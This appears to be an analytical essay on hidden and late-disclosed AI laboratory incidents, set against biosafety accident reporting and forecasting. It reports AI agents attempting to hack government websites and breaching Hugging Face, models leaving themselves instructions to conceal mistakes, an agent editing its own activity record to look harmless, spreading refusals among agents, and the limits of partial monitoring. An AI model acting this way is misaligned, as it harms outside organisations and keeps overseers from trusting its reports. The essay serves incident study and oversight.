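One of the three targets was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, which the agent contacted on 20 and 21 June. Marles said that contacts with that agency and two others appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. Cable and colleagues classed this case as an attempted hack. Both descriptions could be partly right, because the attempt failed and the agent then obtained a file that was already public. But a reader who relied on the minister's description would not have counted the case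 as an incident.

Transluce's work also seems to have informed OpenAI's next disclosure. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that its agents had used Census Bureau data and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in unexpected ways. OpenAI found no access to non-public information. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, Transluce had alerted OpenAI to new details about some of this activity. The same day, Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education site, and the department said it had found no sign of impact.

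Five days later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, added reports of a failed attempt against Canada's national archives and aggressive probing of sites belonging to many American federal and state agencies. They could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI. Outsiders can often show that an agent visited a website, but showing whose agent it was is much harder without the developer's records.

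The most recent disclosures came in October. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its systems and found edits, heavy traffic and some failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, all by OpenAI's agents (Willison, 2026). On 14 October, volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* described models from other developers, including xAI's Grok 4.5, trying to get past checks on an Environmental Protection Agency site. These attempts occurred during runs of public benchmarks, which anyone with access to a model can carry out, so they may not be incidents at an AI laboratory.

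### Incidents with no outside victim

Most of the incidents above touched somebody else's computers, which gave an outsider at least a chance of finding them. If an incident stays within the developer's own systems, outsiders usually have nothing to find. Lemieux and Abouzeid catalogued incidents with an accessible primary source between February and September 2026, and their catalogue includes only about six of this kind:

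- The message board at OpenAI, in its first two weeks, before the agents reached the internet.
- Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model that, during training, left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes.
- Another OpenAI model that wrote 27 sets of instructions to itself, including one that gave it a new persona.
- An agent at Anthropic that deleted other jobs on the company's systems, probably by accident.
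- A Claude agent that declined part of an experiment and recorded its refusal in a shared notebook, after which other agents also declined.
- A Claude model that talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business.

The last case is doubtful, because it happened in a test with an invented business and no real customers. All six come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the public knows about them mainly because those companies described them. The catalogue leaves out incidents known only from press reports, so a few others may be public, but the number is still tiny for companies that train and test models all day.

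Dates are also scarce. OpenAI took six weeks to catch the instructions to conceal mistakes, using a monitor that covered 20 per cent of the samples. Anthropic's staff took three days to notice the spreading refusals because the usual measurements looked normal. Only the message board has dates for both its start and its first public account, which give a disclosure lag of 85 days.

The message board is also a special case because it led to the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI described it publicly while explaining that attack. If the agents had kept using it only to exchange files, OpenAI would have had much less reason to mention it, and the outage and the rebuilt service would have meant nothing to outsiders.

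Both companies have since promised more regular disclosure. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and warned that its reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic is setting up a regular process with criteria for what it will report and when. The public may therefore learn of more incidents without outside victims, but the companies will still choose which ones to describe.

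## Whether the biosafety precedent applies to AI laboratories

Outsiders can't count the incidents that AI companies keep to themselves, so it is tempting to infer their number from a field with a longer record. The inference has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Pathogen laboratories had legal duties to report accidents and faced inspections, yet they disclosed accidents late and incompletely.
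2. The causes were unclear definitions, fear of blame, workload and official secrecy.
3. AI laboratories share enough of these causes.
4. No difference between the two fields offsets them.
5. Therefore, many AI laboratory incidents are probably hidden or delayed.

### Earlier comparisons with biosafety

Several writers have compared AI with pathogen research, but nobody seems to have published this argument. *Catching bugs*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examined the Federal Select Agent Program as a model for regulating AI and judged its effect positive overall. The paper focused on registration and inspection. Its conclusion is compatible with the argument above, because a programme can make laboratories safer and still publish almost nothing about their accidents.

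Ortega's proposed reporting duty also draws on aviation and nuclear power. Ortega did not specify how companies would discover incidents or how hard they should look for them, and much of the delay in 2026 arose at this stage.

Two other proposals concern accidents with real microbes. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, and the Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) both warn that AI-assisted biology could lead to laboratory accidents as well as deliberate misuse. GovAI wants a central registry of incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology, building on schemes like the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP). The registry's designers would have to be careful when building on FSAP, because federal agencies can't release select agent notices under the Freedom of Information Act.

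After the Hugging Face breach, some security researchers began calling such escapes "AI lab leaks", according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*. They were comparing speed of spread, since an AI agent needs only an open connection while a virus needs hosts and time. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) likened the warnings about AI to the dispute over gain-of-function research, but mostly discussed biological weapons.

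*Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026) makes the closest comparison. Rasmussen, a virologist, retold the year's AI breaches as a satire about viruses leaking from rival laboratories, one of which admits its leak only because its infected competitors are about to report it. She wanted to show that the public would never let virologists regulate themselves as AI companies do, so she used biosafety as a good example rather than the bad one it is in the argument above. She is right that virologists work under far more rules, but her claim that they proactively comply with the law is too generous to the field as a whole, given that Texas A&M did not report an infection for a year.

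Other commentators prefer different analogies. Hindustan Times' *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabe Weil to make AI companies pay for any harm their models cause, even if nobody was careless, as the owner of a wild animal would. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, compared each organisation that runs AI agents to the owner of a small chemical plant. These analogies are about who should pay or take precautions and have little bearing on how many incidents stay hidden.

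The gap may exist partly because few people have looked. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. It states in a heading that nobody has systematically applied lessons from other sectors to AI incidents.

### Late reports among many prompt ones

The best support for the claim about pathogen laboratories comes from places where the rules should have worked. CDC helps run the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), yet its own influenza laboratory took 47 days to report that a select agent had been shipped by mistake.

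But people know about that case and most of the others because something went wrong with them. Journalists who request files are looking for failures, and they rarely write about a needlestick that a laboratory reported to the regulator the same day. Ordinary reporting looks much better. In Canada, the median time for an exposure report to reach the government in 2024 was five days. FSAP received 273 reports of releases that year, 83 of them from registered laboratories, which suggests that many institutions report.

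This objection is strong against the claim that regulators usually learn of accidents late, but much weaker against the claim that the public does. The 2002 secrecy provision applies to both prompt and late notices, regardless of which accidents journalists choose to report on. The premise is defensible if it means that regulators sometimes learned of accidents late and the public seldom learned anything specific.

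### A cause missing from the list

Three of the four causes have good evidence. CDC's team lead thought that no release had occurred, eight of 21 institutions cited fear of the consequences to the inspector general, and an act of Congress keeps the notices secret. The evidence on workload is weaker. Three of the same institutions called reporting burdensome, and CDC's branch chief was busy securing the virus, but nobody has shown that busy laboratories report later than less busy ones.

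The list also omits ignorance. In the anthrax and smallpox cases, staff did not report the problem only because they did not know about it, so clearer definitions and kinder managers would have made no difference.

The comparison with AI is stronger if it covers incidents that laboratories don't know about as well as those they hide. Anthropic took three days to start notifying the victims of its first three breaches, but it had taken months to look for them. Participants at the London meeting made a similar point about AI incidents in general, which The Future Society said surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. When a company has said nothing about incidents, outsiders should therefore consider that it may not know of any because it has not looked.

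### How well the causes match

The biosafety precedent matches AI laboratories most closely in its unclear definitions. The experts in London found no settled definition of "incident". Some definitions count only proven harm, and others include near misses and hazards. The American state laws mostly require harm. According to *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biodefence, New York's original bill would have required reporting of the Hugging Face breach, so the gap in the final law may have been a political choice. Nobody seems to have intended the gap that CDC's influenza team ran into, so that kind of gap should be easier to close.

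Ortega's definition would close much of this gap. A company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its model poses no unacceptable danger, and report any event that weakened a claim in it, even if the event caused no harm. Ortega acknowledged that a company could reduce its duty to report by claiming less. He suggested that a government body might review each case before release to make sure it contained the important claims.

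Fear of blame discourages reporting in both fields, though it affects different people. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that a company that shares an incident suffers the embarrassment alone, while everyone benefits from the lesson. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) added that companies hold back especially when they can't trust their competitors to be equally open. Around 2023, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues knew of no incident reporting policy at any major AI laboratory, though they cited a GovAI survey from that year in which 76 per cent of 51 respondents strongly agreed that laboratories should report accidents and near misses to the state and to each other.

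In a pathogen laboratory, a worker who pricks her finger may be the only witness, and she may fear losing her job if she reports it. An engineer who finds a model's misbehaviour in a log probably did not cause it and has less reason to keep quiet, unless reporting it would delay a launch. At an AI company, the managers who decide what to tell outsiders are therefore more likely than engineers to be reluctant to disclose incidents.

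Workload may be a bigger problem for AI companies than for pathogen laboratories. OpenAI expects to spend months reviewing its agents' past activity, and it can't report incidents in records it hasn't yet read. Official secrecy has hardly mattered so far, because most of the measurable delay in 2026 came before anyone outside the company knew. Secrecy could matter more once state agencies hold a collection of reports.

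### Logs, victims and detailed accounts

Computer logs are the best reason to doubt that AI incidents will stay hidden as pathogen accidents did. The scientist who contaminated CDC's influenza culture had kept no notes, and CDC never found out how it happened. By contrast, Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions that the attacking agents took over four and a half days, IBTimes UK reported. A company can also search its logs for events that nobody suspected at the time, which a biosafety officer can't do for last year's needlesticks.

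Even with logs, a company can miss incidents if it searches them poorly. Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that the company later recovered by copying the attacker's decoding method. Anthropic's first scan missed a breach, and its offline monitoring does not cover all internal use of its models. Lemieux and Abouzeid listed these gaps as known undercounts.

Records can also be erased or altered. OpenAI erased its agents' message board when it rebuilt the service. In the British tests, an agent edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, although the testers evidently found out. Stein-Perlman and colleagues suggested that governments could require companies to keep certain records, so that nobody destroys evidence before a proper reporting system exists.

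If companies keep their logs, fewer incidents should be lost permanently. Logs do much less to prevent delays in discovery, because an incident from 2026 can go unnoticed until someone runs the right search in 2028.

Outside victims provide a second check. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack using its own AI-assisted defences. But pathogen laboratories had this check too. A poultry laboratory exposed CDC's influenza mix-up, and a private company exposed Dugway's live anthrax. Outsiders did not reliably detect incidents in either field. Two of Anthropic's first three victims had noticed nothing until the company contacted them, and the Australian government missed the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

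The long accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published count in their favour, because a company set on secrecy would not have invited outside investigators or corrected its own first explanation. But CDC also published long, self-critical reports in 2014, and readers learned little from them about accidents at other laboratories. A detailed account is evidence that a company was candid about the incident it describes, but readers can't infer from it how many others the company left out.

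Commentators have exaggerated in both directions. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on the breach, claims that people know about AI containment failures only because somebody volunteered the information, but outside researchers found agents' posts and scans on the open web. Hindustan Times accused OpenAI of keeping its attack on Hugging Face secret until the victim went public, but the known dates suggest that OpenAI did not link its models to the attack until four days after Hugging Face announced it.

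### Fewer outsiders with a right to look

Other differences make AI incidents easier to hide. No one can use records requests to obtain private AI companies' files, and financial filings don't provide the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and of companies' disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission, had to exclude private companies. Its data linked OpenAI, one of the excluded companies, to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

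AI companies also have no equivalent of the inspectors who visit select agent laboratories every two or three years. This may matter less than it seems, because those inspectors missed Dugway's faulty method for a decade. But they could enter a laboratory without depending on its goodwill, unlike METR's investigators at OpenAI.

Larger commercial stakes are usually a reason for silence. A university might lose a grant over an accident, while an AI company might lose customers or have to postpone a model worth billions. But a story about a model's frightening skill at hacking can also advertise the model. Hindustan Times noted that cynics dismissed OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings as publicity seeking, though it considered this motive unlikely because few companies seek attention by attacking another firm. The mixed incentive may still affect which incidents become public, since a company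 gains little by announcing that an agent accidentally deleted a colleague's jobs.

The legal duties are also new. If AI companies learn to report as gradually as laboratories under FSAP seem to have done, the first official totals will be too low, and a later rise will be weak evidence that models have become more dangerous.

Finally, an unauthorised act by a model may leave no infection to diagnose and no missing vial to look for. When someone does notice harm, they may not connect it with AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four stages at which an incident can drop out before it reaches a public database:

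- Detection: the harm has to be noticeable.
- Attribution: someone has to recognise it as a failure of an AI system.
- Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who reports it.
- Capture: the database has to pick up the report.

The attribution stage matters less for pathogens than for AI incidents. If a researcher who studies *Brucella* develops brucellosis, the laboratory is an obvious suspect once a doctor makes the diagnosis. A malicious software package has no such obvious link to its source. When a Claude model published one on PyPI, apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic. Under the framework, biases at the four stages also multiply. If each stage lost half of the incidents that reached it, only one in sixteen would enter the database.

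### A tube in a freezer and a file on a server

Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In one, a government laboratory mails a tube labelled H9N2 that also contains some H5N1. The recipient uses it in an experiment where the two viruses behave alike, never tests for H5N1, and puts the rest in a freezer. In the other, a model in training finds a password on its developer's network, opens a folder it has no permission to use, and copies the answers to its test. It touches no outside system and damages nothing.

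| | Contaminated tube | Model's unauthorised act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Virus in the tube, and perhaps in the sender's stock | A log of the model's commands |
| Who can examine it | Sender and recipient | The developer |
| What would reveal it | A test for H5N1 | A monitor or a later search |
| Who should hear next | FSAP | Probably nobody outside the company |
| When the public learns | After an announcement or a successful records request, if ever | When the company chooses, if ever |

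Nobody knows about the tube the next morning, but monitoring may have revealed what the model did. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. At that rate, if samples are chosen at random, a monitor has a one in five chance of examining any given bad sample. If the model does the same thing in ten samples, the chance of examining at least one is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Even then, the monitor may miss the problem, and OpenAI took six weeks to catch the instructions to conceal mistakes.

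A year later, the AI company is better placed than the government laboratory to discover its incident. One well-designed search could find the copied answers in an afternoon. Someone at the laboratory would have to thaw the right tube and run the right test to find the H5N1, and a technician may already have destroyed the sample during routine cleanup.

Outsiders can discover H5N1 in the tube more easily than copied answers in the AI company's logs. The recipient can test the tube without asking the sender, and a laboratory that finds H5N1 should tell FSAP, even though the case fits the definition of a release badly. Nobody outside the AI company can search its logs. If its staff find the copied answers, the state laws probably don't require a report, because nobody was hurt and cheating on a test hardly shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

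The public may never learn of an accident involving a tube at a biology laboratory or an incident involving a model at an AI company. The tube accident would most likely stay hidden because nobody ever discovered it, and the model incident because the company discovered it but saw no need to mention it.

### Mechanisms transfer, rates do not

The causes of late disclosure in biosafety apply fairly well to AI laboratories, which have already misjudged the safety of a test, left a warning with the wrong people, and failed to search their own records. A year of AI incidents can't show how long such failures last, but the biosafety precedent shows that they can last for decades, even in a field with legal duties, inspectors and mostly honest staff. Forecasters should therefore not assume that the new state laws will soon reveal every incident.

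Rates of unreported biosafety accidents can't be carried over to AI laboratories. Even biosafety has no single rate. At the Brazilian institute, the share of accidents that went unreported varied greatly with the type of accident, and some types, such as bruises from horses, have no obvious equivalent in a data centre. The delays before accidents became public don't carry over either. The seven-year median in the records-request cases reflects American secrecy law and the interests of a few journalists, and an AI incident that began in 2026 can't yet have been hidden for seven years.

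AI has no reliable failure rate either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gathered 487 public disclosures about AI agents, but treats them as a selected sample and gives no failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents were running. Lemieux and Abouzeid found only one report in their record that gave a total number of runs, the British institute's, with 10 bad runs out of 122. The institute had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, so even that figure doesn't represent ordinary use.

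The "dark figure", a term borrowed from criminology, refers to the incidents missing from the record. Criminologists estimate hidden crime partly by asking people whether they have been victims. A similar survey of website owners might uncover some AI incidents, but it would miss any that stayed inside a developer's systems.

The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that some AI incidents are very probably hidden or delayed. The biosafety record can't show that there are many. Better evidence for that comes from OpenAI, which said it was notifying dozens of third parties while still reading its logs. Those incidents reached other parties' systems. The evidence from both fields doesn't give even a rough number for incidents that never left the company.

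## What undisclosed incidents do to a forecast

Anyone forecasting AI laboratory incidents in 2027 has to distinguish the probability that an incident happens from the probability that a question about it resolves yes. A yes resolution also requires somebody to publish enough about the incident before the deadline.

### From an incident to a "yes"

Suppose incidents happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per year, and a share c of them eventually become public in enough detail to settle a forecasting question. For an incident in that share, F(t) is the probability that it becomes public within time t of happening, so F describes the disclosure lag. The question opens at time 0 and resolves at time T.

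In a short interval of length ds around time s, r ds incidents happen on average. Each has T − s left in which to surface, so the expected number from that interval that are public at time T is r c F(T − s) ds. Adding up all the intervals from 0 to T gives the expected number of public incidents, M:

M = r c ∫₀ᵀ F(T − s) ds

If incidents happen independently, and each becomes public or stays hidden independently of the others, the number of public incidents follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of unrelated random events. The probability of a count of zero is then exp(−M). The question resolves yes if the count is at least one:

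P(yes by T) = 1 − exp(−r c ∫₀ᵀ F(T − s) ds)

Epidemiologists use the same structure for diseases that doctors report late. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) describes several applications, including a study of how long AIDS diagnoses took to reach a national surveillance centre.

In the formula, r and c appear only as a product. Two incidents a year with half disclosed produce the same forecast as 20 a year with one in twenty disclosed. A forecaster could predict resolutions accurately for years without learning how many incidents happen. Lists of known accidents have the same limit. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents over 42 years, or about 1.7 a year. That figure estimates rc for the kinds of events it covers, and r could be much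 higher.

### A worked example

In an invented case, r = 2 a year, c = 0.5 and the lag is exponential with a mean of six months, so F(t) = 1 − exp(−2t), with t in years. Under this curve, many disclosed incidents surface within weeks, and a few take more than a year.

The probability of at least one incident during the year is 1 − exp(−2), or 86 per cent. For a question that resolves at the end of the year, the integral is 0.568. Since rc is 1, the probability of a yes is 1 − exp(−0.568), or 43 per cent. Incidents late in the year have little time to become public. An incident on 1 April that will eventually be disclosed has a 78 per cent chance of being public by the end of December, compared with about 16 per cent for one on 1 December.

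If the resolver waits one more year for news but still counts only incidents from the first year, the integral becomes ∫₀¹ F(2 − s) ds = 0.941, and the probability of a yes rises to 61 per cent. It can never exceed 1 − exp(−1), or 63 per cent, however long the resolver waits, because half the incidents are never disclosed.

A "no" at the end of the first year is weak evidence that nothing happened. In this model the number of hidden incidents doesn't depend on the number of public ones, so the expected number still hidden is 2 − 0.568 = 1.432. The probability that at least one incident happened is therefore 76 per cent, down from 86 per cent. Another year without a disclosure lowers it to 65 per cent. A forecaster who is unsure of r should update more than this, because the lack of disclosures is some evidence that incidents are rare.

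The hidden share matters proportionally even more for rare events. If incidents happen once every ten years on average and half of them are disclosed, the probability of an incident in a given year is 9.5 per cent, but the probability that the question can ever be resolved yes is 4.9 per cent.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that incidents are independent. According to a news report that Willison quoted, the testing firm Irregular ran the May test in which Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, and was also involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Incidents with a shared cause tend to cluster, which lowers the chance of seeing at least one. If the two incidents a year always came as a pair from one badly configured test, the probability of at least one incident in a year would fall from 86 to 63 per cent. Disclosures also cluster. For example,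 Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published.

### Why recent lags look short

Estimating F from incidents that are already public underestimates the average lag, because incidents with long lags may not be public yet. Statisticians call this right truncation. Seaman and colleagues illustrate it with people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that group whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within about five days, so the most recent cases make the disease seem to kill much faster than it does.

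The bias in the invented example is large. The true average lag is six months, but the incidents that are public by the end of the first year have an average lag of just under three months. If the true average were two years, the visible average would be about three and a half months, so a fourfold increase in the true lag would raise the visible lag by less than a month. If incidents occur at a constant rate and the lag is exponentially distributed, the expected visible average after one year can't exceed four months, however long the true average is.

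By the same reasoning, nine months of observation should show an average lag of about three months at most. The nine dated lags of 2026 average about 108 days, slightly more than that, using the middle of the month where only the month is known. Nine cases are too few to fit a curve, and several of them came out together because of the searches that followed the Hugging Face breach. But they are not evidence that AI incidents usually surface within a few months, because the same figures would be compatible with an average lag of several years.

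More sophisticated statistics can't fully solve the problem. Seaman and colleagues show that if some delays are longer than the period of observation, a forecaster can't tell from the data alone what share of cases have such delays, and the share could be anything from almost none to almost all. A forecaster can assume a curve and extrapolate, but a good fit over the first nine months isn't evidence that the curve holds in later years. Similarly, nobody can yet separate c from F, because in 2026 an incident that will surface in 2040 looks the same as one that never will.

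Delays also distort trends. According to *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, they can make recent case numbers seem to decline. In the invented example, about 85 per cent of the January incidents that will ever be disclosed are public by the end of December, compared with 8 per cent of the December ones. Although the incident rate stays constant all year, a monthly chart would show it falling by about nine-tenths.

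### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many cases nobody has recorded. *Estimating regional prevalence of chronic hepatitis C with a capture-recapture analysis* traces it to ecology. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second sample. If a fifth of the second sample is marked, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the population.

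Two lists of incidents can replace the two catches. Suppose AI companies have announced 12 incidents, outside researchers have found 10 on the open web, and 4 are on both lists. Eight are then only on the companies' list and six only on the researchers'. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* estimates the number of cases missing from both lists by multiplying the two "only" figures and dividing by the overlap, which here gives 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Adding the 18 known incidents gives an estimated total of 30. The reasoning is that the companies had announced 4 of the researchers' 10 incidents, so they have probably announced about 40 per cent of all incidents, and 12 is 40 per cent of 30.

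The estimate is fragile because the counts are small. If one of the four matches were actually two separate incidents, the overlap would fall to three and the estimated total would rise to 40.

The method works best when the lists are compiled for different reasons and every case has some chance of appearing on each. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* compared official death records for 2015 with The Counted, a news-based list. The official records had classified only about 45 per cent of the matched cases as deaths caused by law enforcement. But every such death leaves a body and normally a death certificate, and journalists can learn of it without the coroner's help.

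An incident inside an AI company may leave no evidence that an outsider can find. Suppose that, besides the 30 incidents above, there were another 70 that never touched an outside system and that the companies told nobody about. Those 70 appear on neither list, so the estimate stays at 30 when the true total is 100. The method would still account for the 12 missing incidents that resemble the known ones, but it can't detect a group that the same secrecy keeps off both lists.

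The lists also influence each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that when a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, the estimate comes out too low. In 2026, outside researchers searched for phrases from known agents' posts, and Transluce alerted OpenAI to activity that OpenAI then announced. Both increase the overlap. If the overlap above were 8 instead of 4, the estimated total would be 15. The estimate can also come out too high, if companies don't announce what outsiders have already published.

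With only two lists, we can't test whether they are independent, according to *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*. A third list, such as reports from victims, would help with incidents that reached other organisations, but not with the hidden 70. Those would have a chance of being counted if an inspector or auditor could read a random sample of a company's logs.

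### Biosafety lags as scenarios

The biosafety cases can't give us a value of F for AI companies, but they can show how much the answer depends on F. The table keeps r at 2 and c at 0.5 and varies only the average lag of an exponential curve. The question covers incidents in a single year, and the last three columns give the probability that it resolves yes if the resolver rules at the end of that year, one year later or five years later.

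| Source of the average lag | Average lag | Year's end | One year later | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC anthrax accident | 13 days | 62% | 63% | 63% |
| AI incidents of 2026, uncorrected | 108 days | 51% | 63% | 63% |
| CDC influenza accident | 175 days | 44% | 61% | 63% |
| Wisconsin respirator hose | 1,219 days | 13% | 30% | 55% |
| Seven accidents from records requests | About 6.5 years | 7% | 19% | 43% |

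The probability of an incident is 86 per cent in every row, but the probability of a yes at the end of the year ranges from 62 per cent to 7 per cent. Waiting another year almost removes the problem if lags resemble the influenza case, but not if they resemble those of the accidents that journalists uncovered through records requests. The row for AI is probably too optimistic because of right truncation. The records-request row is also imperfect, because it measures only the publication lag and includes only accidents that surfaced.

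The share of incidents ever disclosed, c, matters as much. With the six-month lag of the worked example, the chance that the question resolves yes at year's end is 11 per cent if c is 0.1 and 64 per cent if c is 0.9. A forecaster who thinks these two values equally likely should average the two chances, which gives 37 per cent. Putting the average value of c, 0.5, into the formula gives 43 per cent, which is too high because the chance rises more slowly as c increases.

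There is a little evidence that c is below 1 for AI companies. Saunders reports in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* that an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Saunders rightly treats this as one person's account, and the employee didn't say how many there were. OpenAI may also have disclosed some of those incidents since then.

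### How real questions handle late news

Forecasting platforms already have many questions about AI incidents, and small differences in wording matter a great deal. *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, a play-money market on Manifold, covers incidents that cause more than $100 million of damage. Traders put the probability at 25 per cent. The incident must happen in 2026 and be publicly documented by 31 December 2026. An incident in the last week of December would have only days to surface, and its cost might take months to work out. One trader asked whether an incident from before the market opened would count if it came to light later, and was told that any incident in 2026 counts. That answer covers early incidents but doesn't change the documentation deadline.

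Other questions set a deadline only for the report. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* copies a question from Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores probability forecasts, and has a deadline of 2033. The title doesn't limit when the access must have happened. If incidents have been occurring at a constant rate for a long time, old ones keep surfacing as new ones are hidden, and disclosures arrive at the rate rc however long the lag is. In the worked example, the probability of a report during the year about any incident, old or new, is 63 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a report about an incident from the same year. AI agents haven't been capable of such break-ins for long, so the wording probably has a smaller effect in practice.

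An earlier version, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), had a deadline of 1 January 2025 and resolved no. The page carries the line "Did this actually happen? No". The result correctly records that no such incident was reported, but a reader could easily take it to mean that none had occurred.

Manifold also took from Metaculus a market on whether an AI system will copy itself to 50 devices, and its rules have the opposite gap. A yes requires credible sources and a no requires that no such event occurs before 2030, but the rules set no deadline for the sources. If an AI system spread this way in late 2029 and a security firm did not trace it until 2031, someone resolving the market in January 2030 would have chosen no on the available evidence, even though the rules required a yes.

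Undisclosed incidents can also distort the answers to questions about dates. In November 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) was 20 November 2028. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the July 2026 attack the first "publicly disclosed and verified" case of its kind. The qualifier matters because earlier breaches became public later. If these breaches satisfy the question's rules, a resolver in late July would have chosen a date in July. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July would have moved the answer back to April, and its disclosure on 9 September would have moved it to January, though a still earlier case could emerge.

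Some forecasting questions depend on what a company chooses to announce. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* resolves yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes the attackers stole a model's weights. A theft that a company kept secret would not count and, on a strict reading, neither would one that only a newspaper revealed. The price of 41 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of theft. It could be too low, though traders could also have overestimated how much the companies would disclose.

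A forecasting question about a past event completely separates whether it happened from whether it will be disclosed. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* concerns whether the agents behind the Hugging Face breach took any of OpenAI's model weights. The theft had already either happened or not when, in September 2026, 14 forecasters gave a 7 per cent chance of confirmation by the end of the year. That number is the probability that it happened multiplied by the probability of confirmation if it did. The forecast therefore implies a 14 per cent chance of theft if a real theft had a 50 per cent chance of being confirmed, and a 35 per cent chance if confirmation was only 20 per cent likely.

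Undisclosed incidents matter much less to forecasts of the largest harms, because few disasters that large could stay secret. The Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, for example, requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Investigators would still have to establish that an AI system caused the disaster, which could take longer than counting the victims.

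### Writing a question that survives late revelations

Question writers can avoid most of these problems by setting both a period in which the incident must happen and a later deadline for the evidence. For example, a question could ask, "Will a model under test at one of the named companies enter another organisation's systems without permission during 2027, according to evidence public by 31 December 2028?" In the worked example, the extra year raises the chance of a yes from 43 to 61 per cent, close to the ceiling of 63. If lags run to many years, no convenient deadline will be late enough, and it is better to ask explicitly about reports.

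Ruling later makes forecasters wait longer for their scores, so a platform could issue a provisional ruling at the end of 2027 and a final one a year later. Metaculus allows questions that resolve on early results and then re-resolve if the final results differ. Without such a clause, forecasters may not get a correction, because Metaculus's general policy covers rulings that were wrong "given the information available at the time". If a question resolved as no in January and that was right on the public evidence, it wouldn't clearly qualify for correction when a company disclosed an incident in June.

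Question writers also need a rule for old incidents that surface while a question is open. Metaculus describes a question on whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature. Its author didn't know that Facebook had already done so before the question opened, and the question resolved as ambiguous. AI incidents can raise the same problem. Anthropic's January breach, for example, became public only eight months later.

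A resolver who uses a database has to decide whether to count incidents by when they happened or when they were entered. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July, although the attack began on about 10 July. That difference hardly matters, but counting incidents by date of entry would put Anthropic's January breach in September and could show a surge in the month when companies searched their logs.

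A question's rules should also state what evidence is enough to resolve it. California's yearly summary might show that some developer had a critical safety incident without naming the developer, so it couldn't settle a question about a particular company. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* question, on whether an AI system will scam someone unprompted before 2030, requires confirmation that nobody had told the system to break the law, and evidence of its apparent intent, such as logs of its reasoning. The victim could report the loss, but often only the developer or operator would have those logs. Requiring such proof makes a yes more reliable, but it also makes a no weaker evidence that no such scam happened.

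Someone also has to look for the evidence. According to Metaculus' *Question writing*, the platform normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That is enough time to check the news, but not to compare agents' posts with a company's disclosures or wait for a records request. For its most important questions, Metaculus can appoint a resolution council, which is one or more people with authority to decide the outcome. Sempere (2023) worded many of the questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* for such councils because the questions would otherwise be hard to resolve. A council can weigh conflicting evidence and search for longer, but it has no access to a private company's logs. If it finds nothing, the result is accurately labeled "no qualifying evidence public by the deadline".
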